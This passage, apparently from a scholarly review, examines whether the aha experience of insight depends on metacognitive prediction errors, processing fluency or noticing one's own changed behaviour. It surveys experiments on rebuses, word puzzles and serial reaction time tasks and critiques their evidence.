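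Moroshkina and colleagues partly did this with rebuses, puzzles in which the layout of the writing hints at a common expression. An English equivalent of one is "KNOW LEDGE", which stands for a gap in one's knowledge. They gave 160 Russian speakers 55 rebuses, with 25 seconds to solve each. The participants rated how difficult a rebus seemed from 1 to 7 five seconds after it appeared, and rated their aha experience on a similar scale after solving it.

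People took longer to solve rebuses that seemed harder, by about 2.5 seconds per point of difficulty when the aha was weakest and 1.9 seconds when it was strongest. According to the fitted model, they solved the hardest-looking rebuses about two seconds sooner with the strongest aha than with the weakest, but the easiest-looking ones about a second later. If speed alone produced ahas, faster solutions should have brought stronger ahas for easy-looking rebuses too. The result gives some support to the idea that the aha depends on speed relative to expectation, but the effect is small and an impression of difficulty is only a rough substitute for a predicted time.

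Psychologists in Berlin tested a different prediction, whether a person expects to solve the problem at all. In an online experiment, 39 people saw 60 word puzzles for two seconds each and rated how likely they were to solve each one, from 1 to 5. After a distracting task, they had up to 45 seconds to solve each puzzle. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1 to get the prediction error, so someone who rated a puzzle 2 and then solved it had an error of 0.75. They also adjusted for how long each solution took.

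Instead of a single aha rating, participants rated four components of the experience, and only surprise increased with the error:

| Component | Relation to the prediction error |
|---|---|
| Surprise | Higher when the error was larger, mostly for correct answers |
| Pleasure | No reliable relation |
| Certainty | No reliable relation |
| Suddenness | Slightly lower when the error was larger |

The prediction error was not reliably related to pleasure, which is a problem for the comparison with reward. Its estimated effect was in the wrong direction, while being right multiplied the odds that a participant reported pleasure by about 25. The researchers suggest that pleasure and certainty reflect having found the right answer, whatever the solver expected. They attribute the result for suddenness to very easy puzzles, in which the three words bring the answer to mind automatically. These puzzles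 look solvable at first glance, and their answers also seem sudden.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect on pleasure, because it had only 39 participants and they could answer only yes or no. Expecting to solve a puzzle also differs from expecting to solve it quickly, so someone may be sure that she will eventually solve it and still be delighted to do so in five seconds. Participants had already seen each puzzle once, and the main analysis excluded the 42.5% of trials that they solved in under two seconds, although including those trials did not materially change the results.

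Su and Ye (2025), in *Temporal Synchrony in Bodily Interaction Enhances the Aha! Experience*, tried to change people's predictions through bodily movement. Of 69 students, some copied an experimenter's movements immediately for six minutes, others copied them after a three-second delay, and a control group did neither. All then estimated how long they would need for each of ten puzzles, in which the solver moves strokes from one Chinese character to another to make two new ones. After working on all ten, they rated their aha experiences.

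| | Copied immediately | Copied after a delay | Did not copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took less time than predicted | 50.5% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Average aha strength (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 3.51 | 3.08 |

Su and Ye conclude that moving in synchrony strengthens ahas, probably by changing metacognitive predictions. In their discussion, they write that the students who copied immediately were more likely to overestimate their solving times, but in their data this was true of the students who copied after a delay. The immediate and control groups beat their predictions equally often, yet they differed most in aha strength. Across all three groups, the difference in aha strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), and the groups did not differ in how surprised they felt. These figures do not suggest that any effect of synchrony on ahas comes from errors in predicted time. They are also weak evidence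 against the theory, because the groups were small and the percentages do not measure how large each error was.

### Surprise at one's own success

The Berlin researchers also examined how the four components varied together among correct solutions, after removing differences between people and between puzzles. A single factor accounted for the pattern well. It was related most closely to certainty (0.76), then to suddenness (0.49) and pleasure (0.34), and negatively to surprise (−0.31). Answers that were more certain, sudden and pleasing therefore tended to be less surprising.

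This counts against the premise that every aha includes surprise, but the wording of the question weakens the evidence. Participants rated how surprising the solution was, not how surprised they were to have found it. A solver may be surprised that she succeeded and still find the answer obvious in hindsight. Participants also didn't rate the aha as a whole, so the common factor may reflect how clearly right an answer seemed. Still, in the earlier study *What about False Insights*, surprise also predicted ahas only for wrong solutions, so neither result suggests that surprise is essential.

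People also report ahas after failing to solve a problem. In the rebus experiment, participants who failed to solve a puzzle saw the correct answer and rated their aha again. Their ratings averaged 4.5 when they had offered no solution and 4.6 when they had offered a wrong one, compared with 3.7 for rebuses they had solved correctly. The unsolved rebuses were harder, and the instructions included the feeling of "Oh, exactly!" on seeing an answer as an aha, which may have encouraged high ratings. Even so, seeing an answer supplied by the experimenters clearly can produce what people call an aha.

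Dubey and colleagues' formula does not apply to these cases, because a person who never solves the puzzle has no solution time. One could extend it by counting sudden comprehension as the success and assuming that she understood the puzzle sooner than she expected. But the experimenter decides when the answer appears, so she learns little about her own ability from understanding it early.

Someone who accepts the argument from surprise could instead restrict it to discoveries that people make themselves. It would still cover behavioural switches, which learners make without anyone giving them the answer. Some evidence also suggests that the aha of finding an answer differs from the aha of being told it. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* (Savinova and Korovkin, 2022) compared people who had solved the study's opening puzzle with people who had needed to hear the answer. Whether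 a person had found the answer accounted for about 32% of the variation in pleasure but only 9% of the variation in surprise. If the two kinds of aha differ, the difference seems to lie more in the pleasure of success than in surprise.

### Surprise without a forecast

Surprise does not always require an advance prediction. A woman who finds a goat in her kitchen will be surprised even though she never predicted that there would be no goat, because she knows enough about kitchens to find it improbable. Similarly, a solver may never estimate how long a puzzle will take, yet notice afterwards that she solved it remarkably quickly.

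The experiments on forecasts cannot rule this out, because the researchers asked participants to predict their performance before they solved anything. The question may have created an expectation they would not otherwise have had. In the Berlin experiment, surprise at wrong answers remained high whatever participants had predicted about their chances, so a failed forecast of success cannot explain all surprise. The researchers suggest that these participants could not predict what the answer would be.

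The premise that surprise requires a violated expectation therefore holds only if "expectation" includes background knowledge. A solver can be surprised without a running estimate of her remaining time, but she needs some idea of what is normal for her and some record of how things went, and the dots network has neither.

### Expecting to succeed and expecting a kind of answer

Savinova and Korovkin distinguish predictions about one's own success from predictions about the solution. Someone may be confident of solving a riddle and still be astonished by the answer. Her mistaken expectation would then be about the riddle rather than her own progress, so it would not be metacognitive.

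In their experiment, 93 people in three equal groups worked through eight puzzles each. In one group, the first seven were riddles of the same form with a letter as the answer, such as which letter appears once in "minute" and twice in "moment". A second group's first seven puzzles also depended on letters but looked different from one another. One was to work out whether a woman who likes eucalyptus and electric light, but not pines or candles, is an economist or an accountant. She is an economist, because she likes things that begin with "e". For both groups, the eighth puzzle was to explain how a man could jump out of a plane without a parachute and land unharmed (the plane was on the ground). The third group, the control, had eight puzzles with varied solutions. After each puzzle, participants rated their experience from 1 to 7.

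| Average rating | First puzzle | Seventh puzzle | Eighth puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, similar-looking riddles | 3.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Pleasure, similar-looking riddles | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Surprise, different-looking puzzles | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Pleasure, different-looking puzzles | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

Surprise fell in both groups as participants learned what kind of answer to expect, but pleasure fell only in the group whose riddles also looked alike. When the eighth riddle broke the pattern, both ratings recovered in that group, but neither rose in the other. In the control group, neither rating changed reliably. Across all solutions, ratings of how unexpected the answer was correlated strongly with surprise (0.58) but only weakly with pleasure (0.13).

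These results are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between forecasts and aha experiences, because the researchers changed what people expected. But they do not isolate the effect of expectations about the answer. In the group with similar-looking riddles, the share of people who found the answer rose from 48% on the first puzzle to 100% on the seventh, and the average time fell from 65 seconds to 24. By then, participants had reason to expect both that the answer would be another letter and that they would find it quickly.

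The eighth puzzle helps to separate these expectations. Participants in this group did not take reliably longer to solve it than the seventh, so they probably did not solve it faster than their recent experience would have led them to expect. But the answer was of a new kind, and surprise and pleasure both increased. The most natural explanation is that they were reacting to the content of the answer, although they may have expected to struggle as soon as they saw that the puzzle looked different. A seventh puzzle of the same form may also be boring, which would reduce pleasure whether or not prediction errors produce pleasure.

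Predictive processing offers a more general account of how the content of a solution could produce an aha. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its internal model when the predictions fail. Karl Friston and colleagues applied the idea to insight in 2017. *Prediction error minimization as a common computational principle for curiosity and creativity* (Becker and Cabeza, 2024) links curiosity to expecting that new information will reduce prediction errors, and ahas to the actual reduction of those errors.

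When someone looks at a picture of black and white blotches, her brain cannot at first predict where each blotch will be. Its prediction errors persist until the hypothesis "a dog" makes sense of the whole picture, and then they fall sharply. Dubey and colleagues theorise that the aha is itself a prediction error, because things went better than the solver had predicted. Both accounts could be right, since the first concerns predictions about the picture and the second concerns predictions about the solver's own progress. Becker, Davis and Cabeza combine them, proposing that errors about the problem build up while attempts fail and that the sudden fall in these errors produces a positive error at the metacognitive level. Their related paper, *Neural mechanisms of insight* (2026), describes the aha as an abrupt update of an internal model and tests the idea with similar blotch pictures. An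 abrupt change in the brain's representation of a picture would fit their account, but it would not by itself show that the brain had predicted its own progress.

If a sudden fall in prediction error were enough for an aha, the dots network would come close to having one. Its errors on the hardest trials fall quickly once the colour gate opens, although nothing in the network represents the fall. Anyone who explains ahas by error reduction but denies that the network has them has to say what else an aha requires.

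In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) argue that the brain uses changes in the body as cues to how quickly the errors in a mental process will fall. The expected rate determines how good or bad the resulting feeling is. On their account, the feeling is about how one's own thinking is going, even when the errors concern a picture or a puzzle. They list the aha-experience and surprise as candidates for metacognitive feelings. Their account therefore differs from a pure error-reduction account in also requiring the brain to keep track of the fall in errors.

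### Sudden ease

The psychologists Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber attribute the aha experience to a sudden increase in processing fluency, the ease and speed with which the mind handles information. Their account doesn't require people to predict their own progress. Ease feels pleasant, and people also take it as a sign that something is true. This increase could therefore explain the pleasure, the certainty and the impression that the solution took no effort. It could also explain why people have ahas when someone shows them the answer.

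Fernández Velasco and Loev describe an experiment by Topolinski and Strack that supports the link with pleasure. Participants saw sets of three words, some of which were coherent, meaning that all three words suggested the same fourth word. For example, "salt", "deep" and "foam" all suggest "sea". The coherent sets increased activity in the muscle that produces a smile and reduced it in the muscle that produces a frown. This shows that coherence can produce a small pleasant reaction, although the reaction in an aha experience may be much stronger.

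Moroshkina and colleagues propose that a solver's first impression of a problem leads her to expect a certain level of difficulty. If she then sees the problem in a new and more coherent way, the answer comes more easily than she expected, and this difference produces the aha. To test this, they asked participants to rate the difficulty of each rebus a second time, after solving it or seeing the answer.

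When participants had solved the rebus themselves, stronger ahas came with larger drops in perceived difficulty. For a solution that took 12 seconds, the drop in the model is a little under one point larger for the strongest aha than for the weakest. The relation was much weaker for answers supplied by the experimenters. When participants had offered no solution, the corresponding difference was about 0.3 points, and average difficulty did not fall (5.54 before the answer, 5.55 after). When they had offered a wrong solution, there was no reliable relation. This is awkward for the account, because supplied answers brought the strongest ahas, and its ability to explain them is one of its main advantages.

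The direction of the effect is also unclear. Participants rated their aha before they rated the difficulty again, so the feeling may have made the puzzle seem easier in retrospect. An experimenter could avoid this problem by varying how easy the same answer is to process, for example by changing its legibility, and checking whether ahas are stronger when the answer is easier to process.

Moroshkina and colleagues found further support when they reanalysed another team's data on word puzzles. Solutions with an aha did not seem easier afterwards than other solutions, but perceived difficulty had dropped more. They take this to show that the aha depends on how easy the solution seems compared with expectation. However, the puzzles that brought ahas had also seemed harder at first, which alone would produce the larger drop if the final ratings were similar. The pattern fits a violated expectation,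 but difficult-looking puzzles may also have cleverer answers, which people enjoy more.

### When a signal of ease is metacognitive

Fluency, the ease with which a mental process runs, could explain the feeling of insight without metacognition, or it could be a form of metacognition, depending on how the brain uses it. A process can run easily without anything keeping track of how easily it runs. If ease causes pleasure directly, the pleasure need not depend on any representation of one's own thinking. But if the brain registers how easily an answer came and uses this to decide how far to trust the answer, it is monitoring its own thinking, which is metacognition in the least demanding sense.

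Fernández Velasco and Loev review a similar dispute about confidence. In some models, confidence comes from the same process as the decision, for instance from how quickly evidence accumulates. In others, it comes from a separate process that monitors the decision. Some experimental changes alter people's confidence without altering how often they are right, which is easier to explain if confidence and decisions come from at least partly separate processes. No comparable evidence yet shows that a separate monitoring process produces the feeling of insight.

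The version of the fluency account that Moroshkina and colleagues favour requires a monitor, because the brain can compare actual with expected ease only if it represents both. Topolinski and Reber's version may require less, because the brain needs only to detect a change to register an abrupt increase in ease, and doesn't need a model of the solver's ability. But even this detector represents something about the system's own performance, which the dots network never does.

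The premise that representing one's own problem solving is metacognition is true by definition, but some relevant expectations may not represent one's own problem solving. "This anagram will take two minutes" could be a belief about the anagram. One could test this by changing something about the solver while keeping the puzzle the same. If Ana raises her estimate for herself when she is tired, but not her estimate for a well-rested friend, she is using a model of her own ability, as Dubey and colleagues propose.

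Even then, a metacognitive prediction error would not be enough for an aha. A navigation device that arrives earlier than it predicted has made a positive error about its own performance, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. At most, the argument from surprise shows that such an error is necessary.

### Automatic monitoring and deliberate reflection

A solver can predict their own progress without thinking "this will take me two minutes". According to Fernández Velasco and Loev, metacognitive feelings arise when the mind evaluates its own processes without deliberate inference.

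There is evidence that such evaluations can respond to cues a person does not notice. In a 2005 experiment by Goldinger and Hansen, participants judged whether they had met items before. On half the trials, their seat vibrated too weakly for them to feel it, and on those trials they were more likely to call an item old, whether or not it was. In another experiment, disgust cues that participants did not consciously see changed their confidence in judging the direction of motion. Participants could not have reasoned from cues they had not noticed, so at least part of the effect must have been automatic.

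The evidence for the prediction error theory is less direct on this point, because the experimenters asked for deliberate estimates. A rating from 1 to 5 may capture an automatic expectation only roughly, which would make the relation between expectation and feeling look weaker than it is. Su and Ye set out to study automatic monitoring by having students move in synchrony, but they also measured predictions by asking students to write down their solving times.

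Another approach is to make deliberate reflection harder and see whether ahas disappear. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people responded to a simple secondary task while solving problems. They responded more slowly while solving insight problems than when practising the secondary task, and most slowly while solving other problems. Solving insight problems therefore uses working memory, the capacity to hold and work with information in mind, but less of it than solving other problems. Insight could still involve reflection on oneself, because someone who needs less working memory for the problem may have more left for thinking about her own progress. The researchers also measured how people solved the problems, not whether they had ahas.

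The finding that people solve fewer insight problems when they have to put their thoughts into words has a similar limitation. It suggests that describing one's thinking can interfere with finding the solution, but not that it weakens the feeling when a solution does come. Describing one's steps also differs from monitoring one's progress, since a person may say aloud everything she tries without judging how close she is to the solution.

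Experiments that give solvers a distracting second task would be more informative if they measured how often solutions bring an aha, and compared only solutions of similar speed and difficulty. If the distraction made ahas rarer, the feeling would probably depend partly on deliberate reflection. If ahas stayed as frequent and as strong, that would be evidence for an automatic process, but the process could be either a monitor that predicts the solver's progress or a direct response to sudden ease. To tell these two apart, experimenters would also have to change how well solvers expect to do.

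## Whether noticing one's own changed behaviour can produce insight

Löwe and colleagues suggest that a sudden change in behaviour could lead to the subjective effects of insight, drawing on research into how people become aware of rules they have learned without trying. In a 2003 book chapter, Peter Frensch and colleagues proposed that people discover such a rule after noticing something unexpected about their own performance. Esser, Lustig and Haider developed this proposal and compared it with its main rival in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (2021).

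If the proposal is right, a change in behaviour can lead a person to insight, at least in the sense of discovering a rule, but only because she keeps track of how she is doing.

### The unexpected event hypothesis

Psychologists call the proposal the unexpected event hypothesis. Esser (2017), in *The Role of Unexpected Events in the Emergence of Explicit Knowledge*, divides it into five assumptions, which amount to these steps:

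1. A person learns a regularity without being aware of it, and this changes how she performs.
2. She notices the change, because it does not match what she expected of herself.
3. The mismatch makes her look for a cause.
4. She may discover that the regularity is the cause.
5. Her explicit knowledge is then a new representation, which she has built during the search. The implicit knowledge does not itself become conscious.

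Suppose the commuter, while listening to the radio, has started taking the lane behind the station without noticing. For several mornings she reaches her desk ten minutes early and wonders why. She might put it down to light traffic and learn nothing. Or she might think back over the drive and realise that she has been turning off at the station. She works this out from what she remembers, much as she might work out which route a friend had taken.

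Esser and colleagues add that whether a mismatch starts a search depends on how large it is and how firmly the person held her expectation. People expect to get a little faster with practice, so a small gain only leads them to adjust their expectations. A large mismatch with a firm expectation is more likely to make them suspect that they have misunderstood the task. This gives some reason to think that a *sudden* switch matters, since a jump in accuracy like the one in the dots task is hard to attribute to practice.

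The second step requires a metacognitive monitor, which Esser and colleagues describe as a process that constantly compares expected with actual performance. They accept that much of this monitoring may be unconscious, but the mismatch must become conscious before it can start a search. The person therefore has some metacognitive awareness, if only a sense that something is odd, before discovering anything. The dots network could not get past the first step because it does not predict its own performance.

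The search can also start without metacognition. Esser counts noticing that no key ever has to be pressed twice in a row as an unexpected event, too. This is a fact about the task, which a person could notice without thinking about her own performance. The hypothesis therefore describes how self-monitoring can lead to explicit knowledge, but does not imply that explicit knowledge always depends on it.

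It also leaves the aha-experience unexplained. In the theory that an aha is an error in predicting one's solution time, the solver is surprised when the answer arrives. Here the person is surprised at the second step, before she has the answer, and her surprise is closer to puzzlement. She may then find the rule by patiently ruling out alternatives and feel nothing special when she does.

### Learning a sequence without noticing it

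Much of the evidence comes from the serial reaction time task, which Nissen and Bullemer introduced in 1987. A participant sees several marked places on a screen, each with its own key. Each time a target appears in one of them, she presses the matching key as fast as she can. Nobody tells her that the target's positions follow a repeating sequence.

Participants get faster with practice. If the experimenters replace the sequence with random positions, participants slow down, and they speed up again when the sequence returns. They must have learned something about the order, yet many cannot describe it afterwards. A few usually can, and the unexpected event hypothesis is meant to explain how they came to know it.

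Researchers often use bets to tell implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge. On some trials a question mark replaces the target, and the participant guesses which key comes next. She then bets either 1 cent or 50 cents. If her knowledge is implicit, she guesses better than chance but bets no more on her right guesses than on her wrong ones. If it is explicit, she puts the large bets on the right guesses.

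The bets measure confidence, which is typically part of an aha-experience, but they do not measure the experience itself. Someone can be sure that the third key comes next without feeling that anything has dawned on her.

### Surprising people with their own performance

Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch tried to create the surprise artificially. In an experiment published in 2005, participants compared pairs of digits in a task with a hidden rule. For two groups, the computer sometimes falsely registered that they had responded before the target appeared. The experimenters told one of these groups that lapses of attention cause such slips, and gave the other no explanation. A control group had no false slips.

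The design is close to a test of the causal reading, because the participants' behaviour seemed to change although their understanding had not. The group without an explanation had more explicit knowledge than the control group in the end, while the group with an explanation did not. Esser and colleagues take this to show that a simpler explanation stops people from finding the rule.

Esser's dissertation is more cautious, because the two groups with false slips did not differ significantly from each other. The fact that only one of them differed reliably from the controls does not show that the two groups differed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an odd event prompts a search than that an explanation prevents one. Esser suggests that the explanation may have been too weak. A lapse of attention might explain pressing a key too early, but not pressing the correct one before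 seeing the target.

In 2009, Haider and Frensch let participants produce premature responses themselves. The next target appeared either 250 or 500 milliseconds after each response. The longer pause gave participants more time to respond before the target appeared, and the group with the longer pause acquired more explicit knowledge. But that group also responded faster, so it may simply have learned the sequence better. Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans had argued that longer pauses give memories of the sequence more time to form.

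Two further results make that explanation less likely. The length of the pause made no difference when the experimenters discouraged premature responses. Artificially inducing premature responses increased explicit knowledge, but only late in training. By then participants may have had firmer expectations for a premature response to violate, but they had also practised the sequence for longer.

Changing the sequence partway through should also surprise people, since they suddenly become slower. In a 2008 study, Dennis Rünger and Frensch interrupted the practised sequence with a different sequence for some participants and with random positions for others, while keeping the amount of practice equal. Esser and colleagues report that the changed sequence led to more explicit knowledge. But according to Esser's dissertation, neither group showed the advantage Rünger and Frensch had expected,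 and the only difference was that fewer people in the changed-sequence group were unable to report any of the sequence.

Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, obtained another mixed result. They trained people on a sequence, then either kept it or replaced it with a new one. According to Esser, people whose sequence changed did not gain more explicit knowledge than those whose sequence stayed the same, which counts against a simple version of the unexpected event hypothesis. But they learned the new sequence about as well as the others had learned the old one, despite having practised it less. This is hard to explain if practice alone makes knowledge explicit.

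A third group had practised only random positions before the new sequence began. This group learned less about the new sequence than the people who had first practised a different one, although both groups practised the new sequence equally. Esser points out that anyone who has already found one sequence has an obvious reason to look for another, which could explain the difference without surprise.

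A person's own actions can also cause the surprising event. Lustig (2022), in *The transition from implicit to explicit knowledge representations in implicit sequence learning*, used perceivable effects of people's responses as unexpected events. These affected explicit knowledge but had little effect on implicit knowledge. Two of the studies in Esser's dissertation likewise found more explicit knowledge when participants' actions had consistent effects. If an event changes what people can report but not what they have learned implicitly, explicit knowledge must depend on something besides the strength of the implicit learning.

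### Blocked and mixed practice

In *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, Esser and Haider (2017) tried to separate surprise from practice more directly by giving two groups almost the same number of regular and random trials, arranged differently. Participants looked for a target picture among six squares and pressed the key for its position. On the regular trials, about half of the total, the correct positions followed a sequence of six. One group practised in blocks, with a run of regular trials followed by a run of random ones. The other group had the two kinds of trial randomly mixed.

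Someone practising in blocks can feel the task become easier and then harder again, although it looks the same throughout. In mixed practice, the differences come and go too quickly to notice. Esser and Haider expected the feeling of a change in ease, or fluency, to act as the unexpected event.

In the first experiment, which began with 120 students, the runs were 22 trials long. The groups learned about equally much, and neither bet more on its right guesses. For the third experiment, with 64 other students, Esser and Haider lengthened the runs to 88 trials:

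| | Blocked practice | Mixed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses, runs of 22 (chance is 20%) | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Right guesses, runs of 88 | 41.5% | 23.0% |
| Large bets on right guesses, runs of 88 | 66% | 60% |
| Large bets on wrong guesses, runs of 88 | 48% | 59% |

With the longer runs, only the blocked group could tell its right guesses from its wrong ones. It averaged 41.5% correct with a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with 9 in the mixed group, so it probably contained two very different kinds of participant. If about a quarter of the blocked group knew almost the whole sequence and the rest guessed right about 25% of the time, the average and spread would be roughly as observed. Other mixtures are possible, but these figures are not evidence that everyone knew a little more.

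The second experiment tested whether blocked practice made people more sensitive to changes in fluency. After training with runs of 22, another 60 students, including a group that had practised only random trials, compared short regular and random runs. The blocked group said the regular run felt more fluent in 49 of 76 comparisons, against 39 of 80 in the mixed group. This difference was only just statistically significant, and the test treated each person's four judgements as if they came from four different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

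If the blocked group did feel the difference, feeling it was not enough. People in the first experiment practised with runs of the same length and acquired no explicit knowledge. Esser and Haider suggest that 22 trials gave participants too little time to find the sequence before random trials interrupted the search, so they lengthened the runs to make the discovery easier.

The third experiment is hard to interpret because longer runs help anyone who is searching for the sequence, whatever prompted the search. A run of 88 trials repeats the sequence almost 15 times without a break. In the mixture, random trials keep interrupting the sequence, and Esser and Haider accept that even people who knew it was there might not find it. The two groups therefore differed in how easily they could find the sequence, as well as in how likely they were to look for it.

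The groups may also have differed in their implicit knowledge. Esser and Haider showed that the groups had similar knowledge after runs of 22, but could not show this for runs of 88, where they found no evidence in the mixed group's response times that the group had learned the sequence. They argue that people express their knowledge less in a mixed condition, and the first experiment supports this, since the two groups performed alike once they took the same test. A better experiment would vary only whether practice contained surprising changes in fluency, then give every participant the same long regular run.

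### A sudden drop in response times

People who can report the sequence after training have often become much faster all at once during it. Researchers have often treated this sudden drop in response times, called a behavioural switch, as the moment when explicit knowledge appears. Lustig, Esser and Haider (2021), in *The interplay between unexpected events and behavior*, asked whether the drop helps to bring about explicit knowledge or results from it. To test this, they made it harder for some people to produce the drop.

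Their participants, most of them recruited through an online platform, tried to catch a mouse that appeared in one of six squares. The mouse's positions followed a repeating sequence of six over 720 trials. On each trial the empty squares appeared first, and the mouse followed after 200 or 800 milliseconds. Participants then had 500 milliseconds to press the correct key, and a response before the mouse appeared counted as a failure.

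For one group, each block of 120 trials had 60 short waits followed by 60 long ones, so participants could learn when the mouse would appear. For the other group, short and long waits came in an unpredictable order, so participants could know exactly where the mouse would appear next but could not time a response in advance.

Lustig and colleagues looked for a drop in response time separately in each of the six steps of the sequence. A step counted if its response time fell clearly below those of the remaining steps and below 200 milliseconds, which leaves very little time to see the mouse and choose a key. A person counted as showing a drop once at least four of the six steps had met both criteria.

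After training, everyone did the betting task. Lustig and colleagues classified a person's knowledge as mostly explicit if she guessed the next position correctly at least 70% of the time and placed mainly large bets on her right guesses. They excluded 25 of the 141 volunteers for low accuracy. The results for the other 116 were:

| | Predictable waits | Unpredictable waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop in response times | 39 of 54 (72%) | 26 of 62 (42%) |
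| Mostly explicit knowledge | 37 of 54 (68.5%) | 38 of 62 (61.3%) |
| Explicit knowledge among people with a drop | 32 of 39 (82%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Explicit knowledge among people without a drop | 5 of 15 (33%) | 17 of 36 (47%) |
| Average share of right guesses | 76% | 75% |

Unpredictable waits made the drop much rarer but did not reliably reduce explicit knowledge. The two groups also did about equally well when asked to reproduce the sequence. Lustig and colleagues conclude that the drop results from explicit knowledge. Once people know the sequence, they can decide whether to respond from memory or keep watching for the mouse. Responding from memory is risky when the waits are unpredictable, and many people who know the sequence therefore don't do it. The same seems to happen in tasks with a colour shortcut, where some people know the rule but carry on as before.

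This comparison is less decisive than it looks. In the predictable group, 82% of people with a drop had explicit knowledge, compared with 33% of those without one. If the drop itself caused this whole difference, about 54% of the other group should have had explicit knowledge, since only 42% of them had a drop. The observed figure was 61%, about halfway between 54% and the predictable group's 68.5%. With samples of this size, the data are compatible with a true rate of explicit knowledge anywhere from about 25 points higher in the predictable group than in the other group to 10 points lower.

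The average share of correct guesses is stronger evidence. It was almost identical in the two groups, and in a Bayesian analysis the result was about five times as probable if the groups did not differ as under the alternative that Lustig and colleagues tested. The 22 people who had explicit knowledge but no drop also suggest that the drop isn't needed to discover the sequence. However, some of them may have discovered it during the betting task, which ran for another 150 trials without time pressure. Esser and Haider checked for such late discoveries in their own experiments and found no sign of them, but Lustig and colleagues report no similar check.

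Lustig and colleagues did not record when participants became aware of the sequence, so the evidence for the order of events comes partly from an earlier study. In 2010, Michael Rose and colleagues interrupted people during training after several fast responses and asked why they had become so fast. According to Lustig and colleagues, the answers suggest that three fast responses in a row already indicate explicit knowledge, and that these responses occur just before the drop.

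### An earlier trigger

The result is compatible with the unexpected event hypothesis, because the surprise could come well before the drop. During the long waits, someone who has learned the sequence implicitly should begin to feel an urge to press a particular key. When the mouse then appears in the matching place, she has reason to wonder how she knew. Both groups had the same number of long waits, so both could have begun to search at this point. The order would then be implicit learning, an unexpected urge, a search, explicit knowledge and finally the drop.

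Lustig and colleagues built the experiment around this idea but did not ask participants whether they had felt an urge or been surprised by it. One would expect the similar levels of explicit knowledge if the urge triggered the search in both groups, but also if both groups had discovered the sequence in some other way.

On this account, a small change, such as an urge to respond too soon, may start the search, while the large, sudden switch follows the discovery. This weakens the suggestion that sudden changes in behaviour lead to the feeling of insight. If a participant in the dots task worked out the colour rule first and switched because of it, the switch cannot have caused an aha that came with the discovery. Her later success might still have made her feel surer or more pleased.

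Whether the change in behaviour or the explicit knowledge comes first may depend on the task. A child in Siegler and Stern's arithmetic study who suddenly answered much faster, before she could describe the shortcut, could have been surprised by the change and searched for the reason. Reliably pressing the right key within 200 milliseconds may be harder without knowing the sequence. Even in the mouse task, though, 12 of the 65 people with a drop did not meet the test for mostly explicit knowledge, so the abrupt change may have come first in some of them.

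### Explicit knowledge through gradual strengthening

In 2002, Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez proposed a simpler account, in which practice gradually turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. As Esser explains it, a representation becomes more stable, so that its pattern of activity lasts longer. It also becomes stronger, with more parts of the brain taking part more actively, and more distinct from other patterns. As it improves, the person may first find that the task feels easier and later be able to report what she has learned.

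On this account, the representation that becomes explicit is the one that was already there, and neither surprise nor search is necessary. However, Cleeremans and Jiménez do not think a representation's high quality is enough by itself to make it explicit. They allow attention some role but do not explain how it contributes.

Cleeremans later added a second learning system, which monitors the first and learns when the first is likely to be right. With Timmermans and Pasquali, he built a version from two artificial neural networks. The first learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9. The second received the first network's internal activity and learned to place a high or low bet on each answer.

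The second network's bets were accurate at first, because the first network was nearly always wrong and the second had learned to bet low. When the first network began to improve, the bets became no better than chance. They then recovered, until the second network bet correctly every time. So the system acquired a metacognitive monitor through ordinary gradual learning.

The current versions of both accounts therefore include monitoring, but they differ on the role of monitoring errors. For Cleeremans, knowledge becomes conscious as the monitor makes smaller errors in predicting the system's performance. According to Esser and colleagues, the process starts with a large error, when someone who thought she did not know something finds that she apparently does. Only in the original version of the strengthening account can practice lead to explicit knowledge without a monitor.

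Esser and colleagues see a weakness in the second system, which is that a learner may come to know that her guesses are good without knowing why. For example, she may be confident about the next key but unable to state the sequence. Ryan Scott and Zoltan Dienes proposed that people first learn in this gradual way that their judgements are correct, then look for the rule that explains their success. This proposal combines the two accounts, but Esser and colleagues say it does not explain when the search begins.

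Gradual strengthening could also produce the sudden drop in response times that Esser's dissertation treats as evidence for a sudden insight. In the dots network, small, regular learning steps can produce a sudden switch, and Esser and colleagues accept that slow learning can underlie an abrupt change. An abrupt change in what a person can report could likewise come from a representation that has slowly grown until it crosses a threshold.

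Experiments that keep practice equal and vary only the chance of surprise are better for choosing between the accounts. Their results tend to support the unexpected event hypothesis, because the amount people could report often differed despite equal practice. However, most of these results have a plausible alternative explanation, and two of the predictions about changed sequences largely failed. Both accounts may also be correct about different people, with some noticing an oddity early and others only gradually becoming sure of what they know.

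### Brain activity before a switch

If people become aware of a rule before they change how they respond, brain activity may show signs of it. Rose and colleagues used brain imaging to examine activity just before each person's response times dropped. Esser reports that it changed in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the lower side of the front of the brain, and in the ventral striatum, a deeper region. Other studies have linked these regions to expected value and prediction errors. In 2012, Wessel, Haider and Rose found that fast electrical activity in distant parts of the brain became more closely coupled at around the same point.

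Esser takes the imaging result as support for the idea that a violated expectation starts the search. This goes beyond the evidence, because a region that responds to prediction errors may respond to other things too. Even if there was a prediction error, it could have concerned the next position in the sequence rather than the person's own performance. As Lustig and colleagues note, the researchers also lined up the recordings with each person's drop. This meant they could study only people who had one, and could not distinguish the moment someone became aware of the sequence from the moment she decided to use it.

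In Schuck's 2015 imaging study of a colour shortcut, early information about colour in the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted who would change strategy a few minutes later. Esser reads this signal as active exploration of the task. It shows that the brain was processing colour before the switch, which fits exploration but would also fit a gradual strengthening of what a person had learned about colour.

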